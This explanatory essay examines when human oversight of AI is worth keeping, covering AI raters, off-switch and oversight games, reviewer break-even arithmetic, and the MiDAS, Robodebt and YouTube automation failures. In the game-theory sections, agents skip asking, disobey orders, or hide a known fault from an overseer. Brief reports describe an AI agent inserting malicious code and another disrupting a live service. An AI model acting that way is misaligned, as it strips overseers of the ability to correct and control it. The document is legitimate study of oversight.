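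To replace a varied group of people, AI raters would also have to show which texts the group disagrees about and how its members disagree. There is some evidence that they can do the first. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that models disagree with people, and with each other, mostly about the same texts that divide people. Some apparent AI errors therefore probably reflect ambiguity in the text.

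Predicting how people split is harder. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models predict what share of people would, for example, label a post hateful or prefer one chatbot answer to another. Some of the models had been trained to reason at length on problems with a single correct answer, such as mathematics. On the cases that divided people most, these models beat comparable models without that training in only 18% of comparisons. A sample of their explanations tended to rest on the assumption that everyone would apply the instructions the same way. The models date from early 2025, so newer ones may do better, but developers still train models heavily on problems with one right answer.

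Small models trained on thousands of human ratings often predicted how people would split better than the large models did. On the most divided chatbot answers, the best small model was off by 9 percentage points on average and the best large one by 18. This result is partly due to the choice of cases, because a model that always predicted a nearly even split would do well on them. On a random sample of chatbot answers, the same small model's predictions had almost no relation to how much people disagreed.

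*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of several hundred answers to open-ended requests. Scores from AI judges and reward models tracked the average human rating less well where people disagreed. Some of that drop may be statistical, since the averages of divided ratings bunch together in the middle of the scale. The models' own answers were also very similar. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, nearly all of them described time as a river or, less often, as a weaver. A company that asks several models for their opinions may therefore get much less variety than it expects, just as nine AI judges with correlated errors were equivalent to about two independent ones.

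AI feedback can also introduce preferences that nobody holds. Before the group-conversation judge was checked against people, it taught the chatbot to speak up after a fixed number of turns, a rule none of the human raters had endorsed. The researchers found the problem by comparing the judge with human votes on 50 moments in the conversations, and then rewrote the judge's instructions. Checking AI feedback can take far fewer human ratings than replacing it with human feedback would.

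### Do people have to be asked at all?

When there is a factual answer, people may have little to add. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found that fact-checking improved when they used either an AI's verdict or a person's, depending on how confident the AI was. But when *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested the idea on a wider range of tasks, adding human judgements raised accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. People were right and the AI wrong in just 8.9% of cases.

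Sophie Bridgers, Rishub Jain and Rory Greig, who worked on the fact-checking study, and their colleague Rohin Shah argue that values are different from facts. Something is a human value only if some human holds it. If nobody would endorse an AI system's action, even with plenty of time and good information, then the action doesn't fit human values, whatever the AI has calculated. People are therefore by definition the source of information about human values, and developers will need to keep consulting them.

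People don't always express their values well. Bridgers and her colleagues accept that hurried or badly informed raters make mistakes. They suggest that a varied group of people could discuss a series of questions, and an AI would draft principles from their answers. The group would criticise the draft, and the AI could point out where their criticisms contradicted each other.

One critic agreed that people are the source but denied that they have to be asked. The critic argued that a committee reviewing an AI's proposals is part of the physical world, so a sufficiently good AI could predict its decisions, and an accurate prediction would make the meeting unnecessary. A real committee can also be manipulated in ways that a prediction built into the AI's decision-making might not be. The critic also doubted that better conditions would reveal what people "really" value, because people's conclusions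 depend on which arguments they hear first, and some people may consider their snap judgements an important part of who they are.

I think the critic is right that the definition doesn't tell us how often to consult people. A café can know a regular customer's order without asking, though the customer's taste still determines whether the order is right. But the café knows this because the customer has ordered many times before and would complain if the coffee were wrong. Bridgers and her colleagues similarly argue that without some human input, nobody can tell whether the AI's predictions are accurate. They accept that people could be consulted less once the AI has proved reliable.

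### How would we check the predictor?

The obvious test is to have the AI predict people's judgements on cases it hasn't seen, then ask the people. Even if it gets all of 300 randomly chosen cases right, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, or 10,000 mistakes in a million decisions. The test also provides little evidence about unfamiliar situations, where a wrong prediction may matter most.

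The test should also cover everyone's judgements, not only the majority's. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) studied models that predict how individual people will label a text. The models did better for people who tended to agree with others, and having more labels from a person didn't significantly help. So a predictor could score well overall and still often be wrong about people with unusual views. Its developers should report results for the worst-predicted groups as well as the average, and ask some of those people why they disagree.

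The test depends on the quality of the human answers it uses. If the developer collects them from tired raters who prefer confident answers, the predictor that best imitates those raters will score highest. This is a good reason to spend the money on fewer, more careful judgements. The critic's doubts about ideal conditions also matter, because someone has to decide how much time, information and discussion the people in the test should get.

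Values also change, so a predictor that was accurate last year may not be accurate now. The developer can notice this without asking everyone about everything. If 70% of people were happy for an agent to delete old messages last year and only 50% are today, a random sample of 400 people would show the change clearly, because its margin of error is about five percentage points. Changes that the AI itself helps to cause are harder to deal with. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues ask how alignment should deal with AI's effect on people's values. A system that correctly predicts that people will approve after talking to it for a month would pass an accuracy test, but passing would give people little reason to trust it.

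Even a perfect prediction of people's answers can't fully replace asking them, just as an accurate election forecast doesn't make the winner president. In Coyne's terms, a predictor can provide evidence of what people want, but it doesn't have their authority. But this argument gives less support to today's human feedback than it seems to. Coyne thinks raters could have such authority only if they were a random or representative group and the developer had agreed to be bound by them. Contractors who grade answers according to a company's instructions usually meet neither condition.

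### When careless approvals become training data

The raters discussed so far knew that they were rating, but developers can also learn from what users do, such as whether they approve an agent's actions. Mitchell and colleagues worry about what happens when those users stop paying attention. If a tired user approves a plan because it reads smoothly, and the developer counts that approval as a success, the next version of the agent learns to write confident summaries and simple plans that are easy to skim. These make careful review harder, so users approve even more carelessly, and the developer trains on those approvals too.

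This can happen without anyone intending it, because approval is a proxy for what the developer wants, which is a correct action that somebody has checked. Averaging doesn't solve the problem either, because it reduces noise but not bias. The professional testers in Anthropic's study approved 86% of the dangerous commands. A developer who trained on such approvals would label most of those commands as good, and taking a majority vote would make the labels worse.

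*When a Human-in-the-Loop Amplifies the Risk of Misalignment*, published by the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, makes a related argument about committees that review medical research. Suppose an AI sorts research proposals by how much ethical scrutiny they need. It can only use proxies, such as whether a consent form is easy to read, and patients may not understand the risks even if the form is readable. Human reviewers are there to notice when a proxy is misleading. But if they rely too heavily on the AI, and it learns from their reactions, it may become better at pleasing them than at finding unethical studies. The paper recommends keeping human reviewers and training them to recognise such failures.

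Both papers describe a possible mechanism, but neither measures how much damage it does in practice. Still, it is plausible and takes fairly little effort to guard against. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to check approvals against independent measures of how well people are overseeing the agent. For example, a developer could plant a known error in the agent's work and see whether the user catches it. The developer could then exclude approvals from users who miss the error, or learn from later outcomes, such as whether someone had to restore a deleted folder.

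### Five bottlenecks in human supervision

Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), argue that developers depend on human judgement at every stage of alignment but have hardly studied it. They name five bottlenecks:

- Biased and context-sensitive judgement. A rater may prefer an answer because of what appeared next to it. AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda adds that such errors can be systematic, in which case more raters won't remove them.
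- Plural and contested values. Raters may understand an answer perfectly and still want different things from it.
- Limited attention and throughput. People can't read everything an agent does.
- Limited counterfactual reasoning. It is hard to judge an action without knowing what would have happened otherwise, such as whether a deleted folder would ever have been needed.
- Expertise-limited verification. A rater may be unable to tell whether a proof or a long program is correct. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that on such tasks human approval is no sign that the work is right.

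Voudouris and colleagues want to strengthen human judgement so that it stays reliable as AI systems take on more and harder work. AI can help with much of this, for example by checking a proof line by line. The second bottleneck is different, because people's values would conflict even if every rater were attentive, unbiased and expert. Someone would still have to decide whether 30 people badly harmed by an answer can overrule 70 who slightly prefer it.

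## When is a fallible human overseer worth keeping?

If everyone agreed on what each of a coding agent's actions is worth, deciding whether the agent should ask a person before acting would mostly be arithmetic. A person who makes mistakes is still worth asking if the harm they prevent outweighs the good work they block and the time they take. But the arithmetic depends on an estimate of how much good or harm an action is likely to do, and a person may be most useful when that estimate is wrong.

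### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether an AI system would let people switch it off. A system that pursues a fixed goal has a reason to resist, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. The paper models the problem as a game between a human and a robot whose only aim is to do what is best for the human.

The robot is considering a single action. Its value to the human is U, which the human knows but the robot can only estimate. The robot has three options:

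- It can act without asking, which gives the human U.
- It can switch itself off, which gives 0.
- It can announce its plan and wait. The human then either lets it proceed, which gives U, or switches it off, which gives 0.

Since the robot has no aims of its own, a company can use the same calculation to decide whether its agent should have to ask. Let p(U) be the chance that the human lets an action of value U proceed, and let E stand for the average over everything the robot thinks U might be. Compared with the better of the other two options, asking is worth:

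value of asking = E[p(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

The part before the minus sign is the average result if the robot asks. The part after it is the best average result the robot can get alone, by acting if the action looks good on average and switching off if it doesn't.

A rational human approves every action with a positive value and stops every action with a negative one. Asking therefore replaces each possible loss with zero and keeps each possible gain. The resulting average is at least as high as both E[U] and 0, so asking a rational human never does harm. It helps whenever the action could turn out good or bad, even if the robot is 99% sure that the action is good.

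Asking an erratic human for permission can be worse than not asking. A person who decides by tossing a coin blocks half of the good actions along with half of the bad ones, so if the action is good on average, the robot does better by acting without asking. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also worked out what asking is worth when the robot's estimates of U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

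value of asking = σ² × E[p′(U)] − |μ| × P(override)

Here p′(U) is how quickly the chance of approval rises as the action gets better, and P(override) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Asking the human is worth more when the robot is less certain and when the human's approval depends more on how good the action is. Asking can't help if better actions are no more likely to be approved.

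One model of an erratic human assumes that the person errs mostly when little is at stake. Under its formula, nobody approves a harmful action more than half the time. Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands, so the formula doesn't describe people who click through approval prompts. For such people, measured error rates are a better starting point.

### How good does the reviewer have to be?

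*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) showed that an AI needs only five numbers to choose between acting, asking and switching off. They are the chance that the action is good, the average gain if it is, the average harm if it isn't, and how often the person decides correctly in each case. The last two correspond to the false-stop rate, f, and the catch rate, d.

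Suppose an agent wants to delete some old files. With probability 0.9 this is worth +1, and with probability 0.1 it is worth −5. These numbers are only illustrative. If the agent never asks, the average result is:

0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4

A reviewer lets through a share 1 − f of the good deletions and 1 − d of the bad ones, so the average becomes 0.9(1 − f) − 0.5(1 − d). Subtracting 0.4 gives what the reviewer adds, before any costs:

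value added = 0.5d − 0.9f

| Reviewer | Catch rate | False-stop rate | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Careful | 0.6 | 0.1 | +0.21 |
| Inattentive | 0.136 | 0.1 | −0.022 |

The lower two catch rates are close to those Yan and Anthropic measured, but the false-stop rate of 0.1 is an assumption. The result for the inattentive reviewer depends on it. That reviewer breaks even at a false-stop rate of about 0.076 and would add 0.041 at a rate of 0.03, roughly how often Claude Code's users reject single actions.

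A review also costs money, about 42 cents for thirty seconds of a reviewer's time at $50 an hour. If +1 in the example means one dollar, the careful reviewer adds 21 cents per deletion and the company loses money on reviews. If it means ten dollars, the reviewer adds $2.10 per deletion, well above the cost of the review.

### The break-even rule

A larger possible harm can make even the inattentive reviewer worthwhile. If a bad deletion costs 8 instead of 5, the reviewer adds 0.1 × 8 × 0.136 − 0.09, or about +0.019. But if the harm exceeds 9, the deletion is bad on average, and the company should compare asking with forbidding the deletion altogether:

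| Harm from a bad deletion | Act without asking | Ask the inattentive reviewer | Ask the careful reviewer | Never delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.49 | 0 |
| 12 | −0.30 | −0.23 | 0.33 | 0 |

In this example, the inattentive reviewer is the best choice only if the harm is between about 6.6 and 9.4 and nobody better is available. The careful reviewer is worth asking when the harm is between 1.5 and about 20. High stakes are a good reason to have a careful reviewer, but if the only reviewer is inattentive, the company may do better to take away the agent's permission.

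More generally, let q be the chance that an action is harmful, L the harm if it is, G the gain if it isn't, and c the cost of a review. Asking is better than acting alone if:

q × L × d > (1 − q) × G × f + c

It is better than forbidding the action if:

(1 − q) × G × (1 − f) > q × L × (1 − d) + c

Both conditions can hold only if d is greater than f. A reviewer who stops harmful actions no more often than good ones is never worth asking, whatever the stakes. This applies to AI reviewers too. In Yang's test of vague requests, none of the three AI reviewers stopped unauthorised actions significantly more often than authorised ones.

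If a company already has an AI reviewer, it should apply the rule only to the actions its reviewer lets through. In Anthropic's study, people caught about 5% of the dangerous commands that the AI missed. Using people as a second check could be worth the time only if they wrongly stopped fewer than 5% of the good commands.

These formulas use averages, so they undervalue a reviewer who misses small mistakes but reliably catches disasters. Using them also requires knowing q, L and G.

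### What if the machine is wrong about what people want?

Suppose the agent estimates the chance of a bad deletion at 0.001 when it is really 0.1. It will calculate that asking the careful reviewer loses about 0.10 per deletion, when asking actually gains 0.21. An agent that decides for itself when to ask will therefore ask too rarely when it is overconfident, which is when it most needs correcting. Making the agent less certain about everything isn't a good solution, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with too much uncertainty becomes less useful.

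*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives orders and may disobey them. The human knows what she wants but sometimes gives the wrong order. The robot infers her preferences from her orders so far, then does whatever serves those preferences best.

A proof shows that the best such robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and that the two behave identically only if the human is perfectly rational. The proof assumes that the robot and the human share the same goal, that each decision is independent of the next, and that the robot has a correct model of what the human might want and how she makes mistakes.

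The researchers then ran simulations in which the robot had a wrong model of what the human cared about. When the model left out some of those things, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. When the model instead included irrelevant things, the robot obeyed more and still did better than one that always obeyed.

A coding agent could go wrong in the same way if its model of a developer's goals covered only speed and storage. Suppose she tells it to keep some old logs because an auditor will need them. Nothing in the model explains the order, so the agent treats it as a mistake and ignores it, even though the order could have shown what the model was missing.

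It can be less serious for a robot to misjudge how often the human makes mistakes. Milli and colleagues proved that if a robot acts on the preferences that best explain the human's orders, misjudging her error rate doesn't change what it does, provided her mistakes follow the assumed pattern. This guarantee doesn't apply to the robot that would perform best with a correct model.

They also suggest a test for missing preferences. The simpler robot should follow nearly any first order it receives, because some set of preferences will usually explain a single order. The designer can therefore have it obey for a while, then check how many of those orders it would have followed if each had been the first. If it would often have disobeyed, its model probably lacks something, and it should keep obeying. In simulations with ten trial orders, this test helped when preferences were missing and did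 no harm when they weren't. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

Later work has relaxed some of these assumptions. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) had the robot learn from a human with limited judgement, and again found that it leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about her preferences. They also considered a human who can't rank some options. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that AI systems must represent such gaps explicitly, because a single precise scale of value is unrealistic even for one person. A single scale is even less realistic for a group that includes both the 70 people who slightly prefer an answer and the 30 it badly harms.

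### What happens when the target leaves something out?

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a system that keeps pursuing a proxy that omits some of the things people value. Resources in the model are limited, so more of one thing eventually means less of another, and the system takes resources from the things the proxy omits.

Suppose an agent's target is to free up storage. Each folder it deletes frees space worth 6 to the company, but the damage from lost records grows with the square of the number deleted. After n folders, the company has gained 6n − n²:

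| Folders deleted | Space freed, by the proxy | Real value to the company |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | 18 | 9 |
| 6 | 36 | 0 |
| 10 | 60 | −40 |

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, under certain conditions, pursuing any fixed incomplete proxy eventually makes people worse off without limit. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable. Second, something the proxy omits must be able to fall far enough to do the damage. If a company has a backup that the agent can't touch, for example, its losses are limited and this condition fails. Third, the system must keep improving its score as far as it can.

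The theorem doesn't establish how soon the damage starts. The first three deletions in the example help, so a short trial could make the target look sound. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists this work among proposals to limit how hard a system optimises. Here, that would mean stopping early.

A proxy that includes everything that matters can still fail if it weights those things wrongly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even a small proxy reward for an intermediate step can cause severe misalignment. In its example, the system collects more reward by staying at that step than by reaching the goal.

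One remedy is for a person to update the target at regular intervals. Someone who looks after every folder can stop the agent at three and keep the gain of 9, while someone who looks after every ten finds a loss of 40. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that updates can guarantee steady improvement, up to a point, if:

- the person sees the state of the world and builds each new target from the things that currently matter most for the resources they use;
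- the system sacrifices what the target omits only when this improves its score, and never wastefully;
- the system changes the world slowly compared with the time between updates;
- the system doesn't interfere with the person's ability to change its target.

If the system can be wasteful, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off at once. The speed condition is hard to meet for an agent that takes 300 actions an hour. The overseer also needs to see what the target leaves out, so a weekly report on storage alone wouldn't help.

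The person in this theorem sets and revises aims, which makes them a human over the loop. The theorem strongly supports keeping that authority and the reviews that inform it, but offers little support for having a person approve each command.

The other remedy is to stop the system from changing anything its target omits. This needs no updates, but it is hard to do when nobody has a complete list of what to protect.

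### When can more autonomy do no harm?

Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, looked for conditions under which an agent can safely decide when to ask a human. At each step of the game, the agent chooses whether to act alone or ask, and the human simultaneously chooses whether to trust the agent or oversee it. The human can change or stop the action only if the agent asked and the human chose to oversee.

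They proved that if the agent gains by acting alone at a point where it would otherwise have asked, the human doesn't lose. The proof needs the game to have a particular structure, called a Markov potential game. In such a game, each player's long-run value splits into a shared part, Φ, and a private part that the player's own choices can't affect:

agent's value = Φ + a part that depends only on the human's choices

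human's value = Φ + a part that depends only on the agent's choices

If the agent stops asking and the human's choices stay the same, any gain to the agent must come from Φ, so the human shares it. The human could still lose through the private part of their payoff. The proof rules this out by assuming that the human gets no separate benefit from being asked (the "ask-burden" assumption).

These conditions are restrictive. The simplest way to meet them is to give the agent and the human identical rewards, but then anything that benefits the agent benefits the human by definition. A company that could be sure the rewards were identical would already have solved most of the alignment problem. The ask-burden assumption can also fail if approving actions helps developers maintain their skills, or if customers value having a person decide.

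Overman and Bayati offer a weaker guarantee when the players' rewards are nearly the same. If each player's reward at every step is within κ of a shared reward, the human can lose at most 4κ / (1 − γ), where γ is the weight on each step's reward relative to the step before. With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 40, which equals the reward from forty good actions if each is worth 1. The actual loss could be much smaller.

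Researchers tested the idea in a small grid world, where an agent had learned a route before they put lava on it. The agent learned when to ask, and a simulated overseer learned when to intervene. Each did so on about 28% of steps, and the rate of unsafe moves fell from about 15% to zero. The overseer knew which moves were unsafe but not how to reach the goal. In a second test, on 144 tasks involving tools such as email and payments, a language model played the human. Neither test shows how a tired or distracted person would do, and both relied on the designers to specify what counted as unsafe.

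### What if the machine knows something the person doesn't?

The original off-switch game assumes that the human knows the action's value. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption. In their example, an agent has code that will delete some files. The developer knows which version of the operating system she has, and the agent knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely:

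| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer has version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks without saying which code it has, the developer should approve only if she has version 2.0, and the average result is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. If the agent instead runs the version 1.0 code without asking and asks only about the other code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. So bypassing a person can be the best policy even if she is perfectly rational.

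But if the approval prompt shows her which version the code is for, she can approve exactly the two good combinations, and the average rises to 2. Garber and colleagues proved that whenever one side can tell the other everything it knows, the side that receives the information can make all the decisions without any loss. Partial improvements are less predictable, and giving the human somewhat more information or letting the two exchange short messages can make the agent ask less often.

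*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) adds private information to the Oversight Game. It shows how an action the agent knows to be harmful can go ahead even though both sides want the same thing. The paper doesn't extend the guarantee that more autonomy can't harm the human.

Suppose a chief executive with no technical training oversees a coding agent that proposes to rewrite a login system. She thinks there is a 30% chance of a hidden fault, which would make the change worth −840 to her. Otherwise it is worth +430. On average, she expects:

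0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49

The agent inspects the code and finds the fault. If the overseer treats its request for approval as routine, she still expects +49 and approves. The agent can predict this, and asking would reduce the payoff by 100, so it doesn't ask and the logins fail.

If she knows that the agent asks only when it has found a fault, she will stop the change when it asks. The agent puts the chance that she would mind the fault at one half. Asking then avoids an expected loss of 420 but brings a loss of 100. Since faults occur 30% of the time, this policy is worth 0.3 × (420 − 100) = 96 on average.

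Tong derives these results for a single decision with two possible states of the code and two types of human, who can only approve or stop the change. Over repeated decisions, the executive could also learn that the agent's proposals are risky by watching logins fail, or by treating its earlier requests as warnings. But requests are warnings only if the agent doesn't also ask about harmless changes. If it asks about everything, she learns nothing from being asked and again expects +49.

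## What happened when organisations removed human checks?

In principle, an organisation can use the break-even rule to decide whether a reviewer is worth keeping before it removes them. Michigan's unemployment agency and the Australian government found out only after removing theirs. By then, the agency had wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of fraud, and the government had sent unlawful bills to more than 400,000. When YouTube sent its reviewers home in 2020, it removed nearly twice as many videos as in the previous three months, and the share of appeals that succeeded rose from a quarter to a half. At Amazon, an AI coding agent interrupted a live service after engineers let it make changes without the usual second approval.

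In a fifth case, the human check was still in place. An AI agent tried to add malicious code to a piece of free software in July 2026, and the person who maintained the software rejected the code.

Having a person check each case would have prevented only some of the damage in the first four examples. Michigan's agency later withdrew 44% of the accusations that an investigator had also worked on, mostly because its staff had been following a faulty rule.

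### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

People who claim unemployment benefit in Michigan have to report their wages, and employers report them too. If the two don't match, the claimant may have lied, or somebody may have made a mistake. Staff at the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency used to decide which. In October 2013 the agency switched on the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which could make the whole decision by itself. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), described the steps:

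1. MiDAS compared the records and flagged any mismatch.
2. It sent the claimant a questionnaire, with 10 days to answer online or 14 on paper.
3. If no answer came, it recorded that the claimant had deliberately misled the agency. It did the same if the claimant ticked certain multiple-choice answers, even if they also indicated that they hadn't meant to give false information.
4. It sent notices demanding the overpaid money, plus a penalty of two to four times that amount.
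5. If the claimant neither appealed within 30 days nor paid, it intercepted their tax refunds, and the agency could then take part of their wages.

An honest mistake isn't fraud, but nothing in the software could tell whether a claimant had meant to deceive anyone.

The agency wanted to automate as much of the process as possible, according to the appeal ruling in FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*. FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016) cites a state document that describes the $47 million system as designed to work without human intervention. CSG, a consulting firm that advised the agency, had proposed a more cautious design in which the software would recommend a decision and an examiner would review it. If the examiner disagreed with the software, a manager would have to approve the change.

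CSG also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to make fraud findings because they thought them too hard on claimants. That hesitation may have let some fraud go unpunished, but it probably also protected people who had made honest mistakes, and MiDAS had no equivalent.

The agency turned off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, after 22 months. Claimants sued, and the US Department of Labor and the state's auditor criticised the system. Claimants had often been slow to object because many learned of the accusation only after the appeal deadline had passed.

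How often was the computer wrong? The agency and the Department of Labor first checked 22,427 fraud findings and concluded that 20,965 of them, or 93%, were not fraud, as Michigan Building Trades (2017) reported. A Michigan congressman, Sander Levin, then called for a review of all the rest, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The results of the full review appear in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). It covered 62,784 findings that claimants had not appealed:

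| How the agency reached the finding | Findings | Share later reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

In most of the reversed cases, claimants had received too much in benefits but hadn't intended fraud. They still owed the overpayment, but not a penalty of up to four times that amount.

The two groups of cases in the table may have differed from the start, so investigators may not be the reason the second group's error rate was half as high. The agency didn't assign cases to the groups at random. MiDAS automatically accused people who didn't answer their letters, and the second group may have contained more people who did, because its cases also involved contact with the claimant, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by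 computer* (2017).

Staff could also reach a finding by applying the same rules as the software. Patti Jo Cahoo, one of the claimants who sued, had stopped collecting benefits in 2013. In May 2014 an examiner opened a fraud case, and MiDAS posted a questionnaire to an online account that she no longer read. A year later the agency treated her failure to reply as grounds for a finding of fraud. It added a penalty of $28,380 to a debt of $7,095. The agency's own witness testified that a claims examiner had taken the actions that led to the finding. If so, having a human in the loop did not stop the agency from treating an unanswered form as fraud.

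The agency began refunding more than $20.8 million after its review. In January 2024, a state court approved a $20 million settlement in a separate class action (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). About 3,000 people were to share it (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, 2024).

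Since August 2015, trained staff at the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency have investigated and decided every fraud case. The agency promised further changes in a court agreement, which it summarised in *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). It agreed to make all reasonable attempts to contact claimants, send its decisions by post as well as email, match wages to particular weeks, and wait for the result of an appeal before collecting money. Michigan later passed a law against fraud findings based solely on mismatches a computer had identified.

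Bringing staff back didn't make the agency's decisions reliable. In the year to September 2016, administrative law judges changed or reversed 41% of its decisions that came before them. People mostly appeal decisions they think are wrong, and they often bring new evidence, so the error rate across all decisions was probably lower than 41%.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme also looked for overpaid benefit recipients. Recipients had to report their income every fortnight, while the tax office held a figure for the whole year. According to Information Age, the scheme divided the yearly figure by 26 and automatically raised a debt if the result didn't match the reported income. Staff had previously checked such estimates before the government demanded money.

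Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job. She claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights and correctly reports that she has no income. Her income for the year is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight she was on benefit. If the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and nobody earning A$1,000 can receive it, she gets a bill for:

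13 × A$500 = A$6,500

The benefit figures are invented, but the method worked this way. Averaging gives the right answer only for people whose income hardly changes, and many people claim benefits because their income has changed. A staff member who asked for the woman's payslips would have seen the mistake at once.

The scheme began in 2015 as a budget measure to recover overpayments. Debt notices went to 526,000 people, according to Information Age. Mortgage Business puts the unlawful debts at A$1.73 billion, raised against more than 400,000 people. The New Daily (2023) reported that the government had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people.

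The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. People who challenged their debts often won, and a tribunal repeatedly rejected income averaging. But the scheme carried on, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out. The government announced only in November 2019 that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income.

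The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia, reported in July 2023. According to a summary of its report, the scheme's income averaging neither produced accurate results nor complied with the law. The commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

The government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement with the victims in 2020. In 2022 it dropped its remaining investigations into almost 200,000 people, about 73,000 of whom had never known they were under review. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

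A lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* summed up the commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop". But the recommendations on automation that the article reproduces call for a clear way to have a decision reviewed, a plain explanation of how automated decisions work, and publication of the rules so that outside experts can examine them. None of these requires a person to approve each debt. Publishing the rules might have done more good than individual approvals, since anyone who read the debt rule could have predicted its effect on someone who worked for only half the year.

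### YouTube and Facebook send reviewers home

Michigan and Australia chose to automate and then failed badly, which is why their cases are well known. YouTube's experience in 2020 is closer to a natural experiment. The company sent its reviewers home because of the pandemic, not because of how well they or the software were performing.

YouTube normally uses software to find videos that may break its rules, and people to decide whether they do. In *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), YouTube explained that when it lost most of its human review capacity, it chose to let the software remove videos without human review, knowing that some of them would have broken no rules. It said the alternative was to remove only what its remaining reviewers had time to check, which would have been accurate but left more harmful videos online.

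The second quarter of 2020 was the first full quarter under this arrangement. The counts of removals below come from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* and the counts of appeals from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. The rest follows from these and YouTube's own percentages:

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
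|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Removals appealed | 166,000 (2.7%) | 325,000 (2.9%) |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | about 41,500 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Reinstated videos as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

People appealed against about the same share of YouTube's removals as before, but won twice as often. This is good evidence that YouTube was making more mistakes. If people had just been readier to appeal, the success rate would probably have fallen, because they would have brought weaker cases. We can't tell from this how many mistakes YouTube made, because nobody appealed against about 97% of removals, and some of those videos surely broke no rules.

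The true number of wrong removals could be much larger than 161,000. In an ordinary quarter, YouTube says, its reviewers clear millions of videos that the software has flagged. If the software had removed a tenth of two million such videos without review, that alone would be 200,000 wrong removals. Nobody outside the company can check how many such videos the software removed.

YouTube's human reviewers therefore had a different job from a developer who approves an agent's commands. The developer stops harmful actions, while much of the reviewers' work was to stop the software from removing harmless videos. In the terms used for AI reviewers, losing the human reviewers raised the false-stop rate. The catch rate probably rose too, because the software could remove harmful videos that would otherwise have waited for human review. For violent extremism and child safety, YouTube deliberately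 accepted lower accuracy, and removals more than tripled.

YouTube removed human checks and lowered its threshold for taking down videos at the same time, so some of the extra mistakes came from the lower threshold. The pandemic may also have changed what people uploaded. The comparison understates any effect if the first quarter already included some of the disruption.

YouTube kept human judgement where it could best limit the damage. It put extra staff on appeals. It also stopped issuing strikes against channels for videos that no person had reviewed, unless it was very confident that the videos broke the rules. As reviewers returned, it assigned them first to the areas where they would make the most difference.

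Facebook and Instagram cut back appeals as well. Normally, a human moderator reviews a removed post again if its author objects. During the pandemic, users learned that the company might not consider their appeals, according to EFF, a digital rights group. In the second quarter of 2020, Facebook recorded very few appeals and Instagram recorded none.
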